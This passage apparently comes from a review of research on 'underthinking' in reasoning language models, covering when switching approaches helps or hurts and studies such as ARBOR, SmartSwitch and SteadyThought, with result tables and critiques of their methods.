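Accuracy rose every time, but larger reductions in switching didn't consistently come with larger gains. The largest gain, 5.8 points, came with the smallest reduction in switching words (14%). On GPQA Diamond, a 65% reduction came with a gain of only 1.5 points. QwQ may have gained on AIME because it switched later rather than less often, or for some reason unrelated to switching.

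One result for QwQ suggests that persistence helped. With 16 attempts at each AIME problem, the share it solved at least once rose from 62.7% to 74.0%, so it was reaching solutions it had rarely reached before. For R1, that share stayed at 89.8%.

The underthinking score also fell, from 40.6% to 35.8% for QwQ on AIME. But this version of the score counts right answers as zero, so it falls whenever accuracy rises. Among wrong answers alone, it fell only from about 66% to 64%. R1's accuracy fell slightly, to 72.4%, when it was prompted to complete every idea.

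The penalty helped less in later tests. In *SteadyThought*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied it to four models and found average gains of 0.05 to 1.75 points across mathematics and programming, with almost no change in length. On AIME 2024, it helped three of the models but lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 3.8 points.

### Changes of approach on the same problem

Comparing traces on the same problem reduces the influence of difficulty. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, did this with over a million traces. They trained three small models with GRPO and tested them every 50 training steps on cryptic crossword clues, MATH-500 and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides blocks to free a car. GPT-4o then marked traces in which the model changed strategy partway through and signalled the change with an explicit cue such as "wait".

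Only 6.3% of the traces contained a change of strategy. For the smallest model, traces with a change reached the right answer 2.6% of the time, compared with 16.4% for traces without one. However, about 83% of the traces with a change came from Rush Hour, which this model almost never solved, so the pooled gap reflects the difficulty of Rush Hour more than the effect of changing strategy.

On mathematics, where the comparison means more, traces with a change of approach were correct 18.4 percentage points less often than traces without one. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared traces on the same problem, the gap shrank to 8.3 points, so differences between problems explained more than half of it. The remaining gap may come from weaker starts in the traces that switched, rather than from switching itself.

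They also applied a stricter definition of "aha moment", which required that the model had failed the problem at every earlier stage of training, had rarely changed strategy on it, and then did better when it changed strategy. Only 1.8% of samples met these conditions. Changing strategy also didn't reliably help when the model was uncertain, as measured by how widely it spread its probabilities over possible next tokens.

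Reconsidering did help when the researchers prompted it. After each model answered, they asked again and added "Wait, we need to reconsider." Accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6% on mathematics, but by only 0.45 points on crosswords. In mathematics, the second attempt corrected about 23% of the wrong answers but also replaced about 23% of the right ones with wrong ones. Accuracy still rose because two-thirds of the first answers were wrong. At those rates, a model that got more than about half its first answers right would gain nothing.

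These results may not carry over to reasoning models that write long traces and change approach many times. The study included R1, but its R1 results are hard to interpret. R1 solved only about half of the MATH-500 problems, far below the 97.3% that DeepSeek reports, and the paper gives R1's rate of strategy changes as 5% in one table and at most 0.25% elsewhere.

### When does switching after a failure pay?

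Whether a model should switch approaches depends on how good its current one is compared with the others. *Know Thy Reasoner* (Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues, 2026) describes this choice mathematically. A reasoner picks one of several approaches and tries it. If the attempt fails, the reasoner either tries the same approach again or switches to one of the others at random.

With two attempts, the gain from switching rather than staying is:

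gain = ρ × sum over approaches of π(1 − θ)(θ′ − θ)

π is the chance of starting with an approach, θ is that approach's chance of success on each attempt, θ′ is the average chance of success of the other approaches, and ρ is the chance of switching after a failure. π(1 − θ) is therefore the chance that the reasoner starts with that approach and fails. Switching helps when a failure makes it likely enough that the reasoner has chosen one of the worse approaches.

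Suppose there are two approaches. A succeeds 60% of the time and B 20%, and the reasoner always switches after a failure, so ρ is 1. If it starts with A 60% of the time, the gain is:

0.6 × 0.4 × (0.2 − 0.6) + 0.4 × 0.8 × (0.6 − 0.2) = −0.096 + 0.128 = +0.032

If the reasoner starts with A, the better approach, 70% of the time, the gain from switching is −0.112 + 0.096 = −0.016, so switching does slightly more harm than good. Switching breaks even when the reasoner starts with A two-thirds of the time. A reasoner that starts with A 60% of the time can still gain from switching, because most of its failures come from B.

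The last column below shows a reasoner that can tell the approaches apart and leaves only B.

| Chance of starting with A | Never switches | Always switches after a failure | Switches only from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.0% | 77.6% |
| 70% | 69.6% | 68.0% | 79.2% |

A model gains far more by abandoning an approach only when it is bad than by switching at any fixed rate. Penalizing switching words changes only how often the model switches, so even the best penalty would miss most of this gain.

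Choraria and colleagues didn't test this part of their theory on real traces, because a "wait" may mark either a change of approach or just hesitation. The theory assumes that the reasoner finishes each attempt and knows that the attempt has failed. A model that underthinks abandons an approach before finishing it, so it has less evidence that the approach is bad.

### Was the abandoned branch still good?

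*ARBOR* uses puzzles in which a program can check whether a solution is still reachable, so it doesn't rely on a language model to judge a thought. The puzzles are logic grids in which the solver works out who lives in which house, the Game of 24, and planning tasks such as restacking blocks. The main results come from 11,718 traces by Qwen3-8B.

A language model first assigns each step one of seven operations:

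- derive a result
- assume a hypothesis
- verify a result
- prune, or reject, a branch
- confirm an answer
- restate a result
- comment without adding content

It also records what the step is about in a fixed format, so that "Bob lives in the fifth house" and "house 5's name is Bob" are recorded as the same fact. A program applies these operations one after another to build a tree. Each node holds the state of the solution, such as the numbers still unused in the Game of 24. The program can then check whether a correct solution is still reachable from that node. Leaving a branch is justified if no correct solution is reachable, but may be a failure otherwise.

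*ARBOR* defines eleven types of failure in three families: repetition (the first four rows below), underthinking (the next three) and unsupported deduction (the last four). The third column gives the typical share of the trace that *ARBOR* attributes to one failure, beyond the step itself. The last column gives an odds ratio comparing traces on the same problem. A ratio of 1 means that traces with the failure end in a wrong answer as often as those without it, and a higher ratio means they do so more often.

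| Failure | What the model does | Share of trace | Odds ratio, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-derivation | Derives a result it already has | 0.3% | 1.49 |
| Derivation after pruning | Builds on a hypothesis it has rejected | 0.4% | 0.90 |
| Redundant re-verification | Repeats a check although nothing has changed | 0.3% | 0.48 |
| Subgoal churn | Sets a subgoal again without progress on it | 0.3% | 1.24 |
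| Branch abandonment | Leaves a hypothesis that could still succeed | 20.8% | 0.83 |
| Subgoal abandonment | Drops an achievable subgoal for good | 46.7% | 1.18 |
| Post-answer attempt | Searches elsewhere or rechecks despite having a complete correct solution | 0.7% | 0.14 |
| Premature finalisation | Gives an answer that its own results or the task contradict | 4.9% | 10.25 |
| Infeasible derivation | Derives something its results don't permit | 2.6% | 4.57 |
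| False rejection | Rejects a good hypothesis for a false reason | 37.5% | 1.03 |
| False verdict | Records the wrong outcome for a check | 0.4% | 1.19 |

Branch abandonment is common, occurring in 47% of traces, but it has no clear link with wrong answers. The model often returns to the abandoned branch (in 71% of cases in the Game of 24, 43% on logic grids and 22% in planning) or finds another way to the solution. *ARBOR* therefore concludes that the main effect of leaving a branch unfinished is wasted tokens. In the planning tasks, however, abandonment was associated with more wrong answers, at least in comparisons across different problems.

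Models probably waste fewer tokens by leaving good branches than the table suggests. *ARBOR* counts everything the model writes outside the branch until it returns, or until the end of the trace if it never does. If the model leaves one good branch and solves the puzzle on another, the count includes the successful work.

A model can also lose a good approach through false rejection, when it checks a hypothesis that could succeed and wrongly decides that it fails. It returns to such hypotheses only about 5% of the time. Telling the model to persist wouldn't necessarily help, because the mistake is in the check.

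### Leaving a finished solution

*ARBOR* reports that abandoning a complete correct solution reduces accuracy rather than wasting tokens. Between 15% and 31% of failed traces, depending on the task, contained such a solution at some point. The harmful overthinking described earlier causes the same kind of loss.

This is consistent with the odds ratio of 0.14, because a model can abandon a correct solution only if it has found one, and most models that find one give it as their answer. By a rough calculation from *ARBOR*'s figures, about 7% of the traces that reached a correct solution on logic grids still failed, compared with about 30% in planning.

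Post-answer attempts explain only some of the failed traces that had contained a correct solution. They appeared in 62% of such traces in Game of 24, but in only 24% across all three tasks. In the rest, the model lost the solution without doing anything that *ARBOR* classifies as leaving it.

### Switching words and dead ends

*ARBOR* also shows why switching words are a poor sign of underthinking. In half of the switches that these words marked, the model left a branch that was already dead. A penalty on these words therefore discourages good decisions about as often as doubtful ones. The words did not mark three-quarters of the steps where the model abandoned a good branch or subgoal.

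Staying with a failing approach too long is also a problem. Traces that ran out of tokens spent 56% of their tokens on steps that had no other failure but could no longer lead to a correct solution, compared with 43% for traces that finished. A model that switched less might spend even more time in dead ends. The earlier finding that deleting failed branches raises accuracy also suggests that staying in one for long can do harm.

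Human annotators agreed with only 14 of *ARBOR*'s 44 labels for abandoned branches and subgoals, compared with 33 of 43 for post-answer attempts. One reason is that the text seldom shows whether a branch can still succeed. When annotators saw the tree for 11 cases they had been unable to decide, they settled nine and agreed with the program on seven. This gives the labels some support, but the test was very small.

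The results may not apply beyond puzzles, or beyond the Qwen3 models that *ARBOR* studied. Within that family, models with 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters abandoned good branches at about the same rate per step.

### SmartSwitch: stopping selected switches

The theory and *ARBOR* both suggest that a remedy should stop only the bad switches. *SmartSwitch* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tries to do this while the model is running. When the model writes a switching word, a separate 7-billion-parameter model, trained to score mathematical reasoning, rates the thought that the first model is leaving. If the score is above 0.7, the program goes back to the end of that thought and inserts a prompt to explore the idea further. It does this at most three times per problem.

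R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's reported accuracy rose from 28.9% to 40.0% on AIME 2024, and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's rose from 30.0% to 53.3% on AIME 2025. The extra prompts alone don't explain these gains, because when the program intervened at every switch, up to the same limit of three, the smaller model's accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 20.0% to 18.9%.

However, the gains depend on the exact threshold. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2024.

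| Model | No intervention | Threshold 0.69 | Threshold 0.70 | Threshold 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.9% | 30.0% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.5% | 43.3% | 66.7% | 43.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 69.7% | 70.0% | 76.7% | 70.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.6% | 63.3% | 76.7% | 63.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 79.5% | 73.3% | 86.7% | 73.3% |

The size of the benefit is very uncertain. Moving the threshold from 0.70 to 0.69 or 0.71 should change the decision for only a few thoughts, but at both of those values three of the five models did worse than with no intervention. The results at 0.69 and 0.71 are also identical for every model, which would rarely happen in separate runs. Zhang and colleagues say they averaged 32 responses per problem, but all ten of their main AIME results correspond to a whole number of problems out of 30, as a single response per problem would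 give.

The gain also depends on the scoring model. The one Zhang and colleagues chose raised R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's accuracy on AIME 2025 by 17 points, but three others raised it by only 1 to 5. Even a reliable gain could come partly from the scoring model's mathematical knowledge, since it guides a weaker model's choice among its own ideas.

### SteadyThought: training models to persist

Peng and colleagues instead train the model to persist with promising thoughts. They detect switches between thoughts by looking for phrases that signal a change and places where the model suddenly becomes uncertain about its next tokens. For each thought, they give the model only the question and that thought, suppress words such as "wait" and "but", and let it continue to an answer. If the answer is right, they treat the thought as promising and train the model to prefer this direct continuation to its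 original one.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 55.4% | 57.3% | −30.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.2% | 84.2% | −34.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 79.7% | 82.0% | −19.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.9% | 87.8% | −20.4% |

These are averages over three sets of mathematics problems and one set of programming problems. The savings in tokens are much clearer than the gains in accuracy. Qwen3-8B's largest gain, for example, was on programming, where its accuracy rose from 71.8% to 83.2%. But three methods that discourage switching without training also raised it to between 80% and 83%, so most of that gain doesn't depend on learning to recognise promising thoughts.

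Training the model to persist could also trap it in a bad approach. To test this, Peng and colleagues had models continue from a first thought that another model had judged wrong. After training, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B recovered in 20.3% of cases, up from 13.2%, and Qwen3-8B in 26.6%, up from 23.5%. So the training didn't make these models less able to abandon a bad start.

### Do the remedies show that early switching causes wrong answers?

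SteadyThought's success does not by itself confirm that models abandon good approaches too early. Its preferred continuations are usually much shorter than the original ones, so the training also teaches the model to write less. Its test for a promising thought is also lenient, because almost any thought will pass if the model can solve the problem from the question alone. Some of the benefit may therefore come from removing repetition and needless checks, which would reduce overthinking rather than underthinking.

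The token savings fit *ARBOR*'s finding that abandoning an unfinished branch mainly lengthens a trace. The evidence that it also causes many wrong answers is weaker, because it comes from a judge with a high error rate, a penalty with small and uneven effects, and a method whose gains disappear when its threshold changes slightly.

A more direct experiment would combine *ARBOR*'s trees with resampling. Researchers could cut traces off at the point where the model leaves a branch, then have it continue many times, half of them with an instruction to stay. Because the program identifies which branches can still succeed, they could compare the effects of staying in good branches and dead ones. They would need to include traces with both correct and incorrect final answers to avoid the selection effect in the branch-deletion experiment. *ARBOR* proposes using its labels to decide when to intervene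 but hasn't tested whether that improves the answers.
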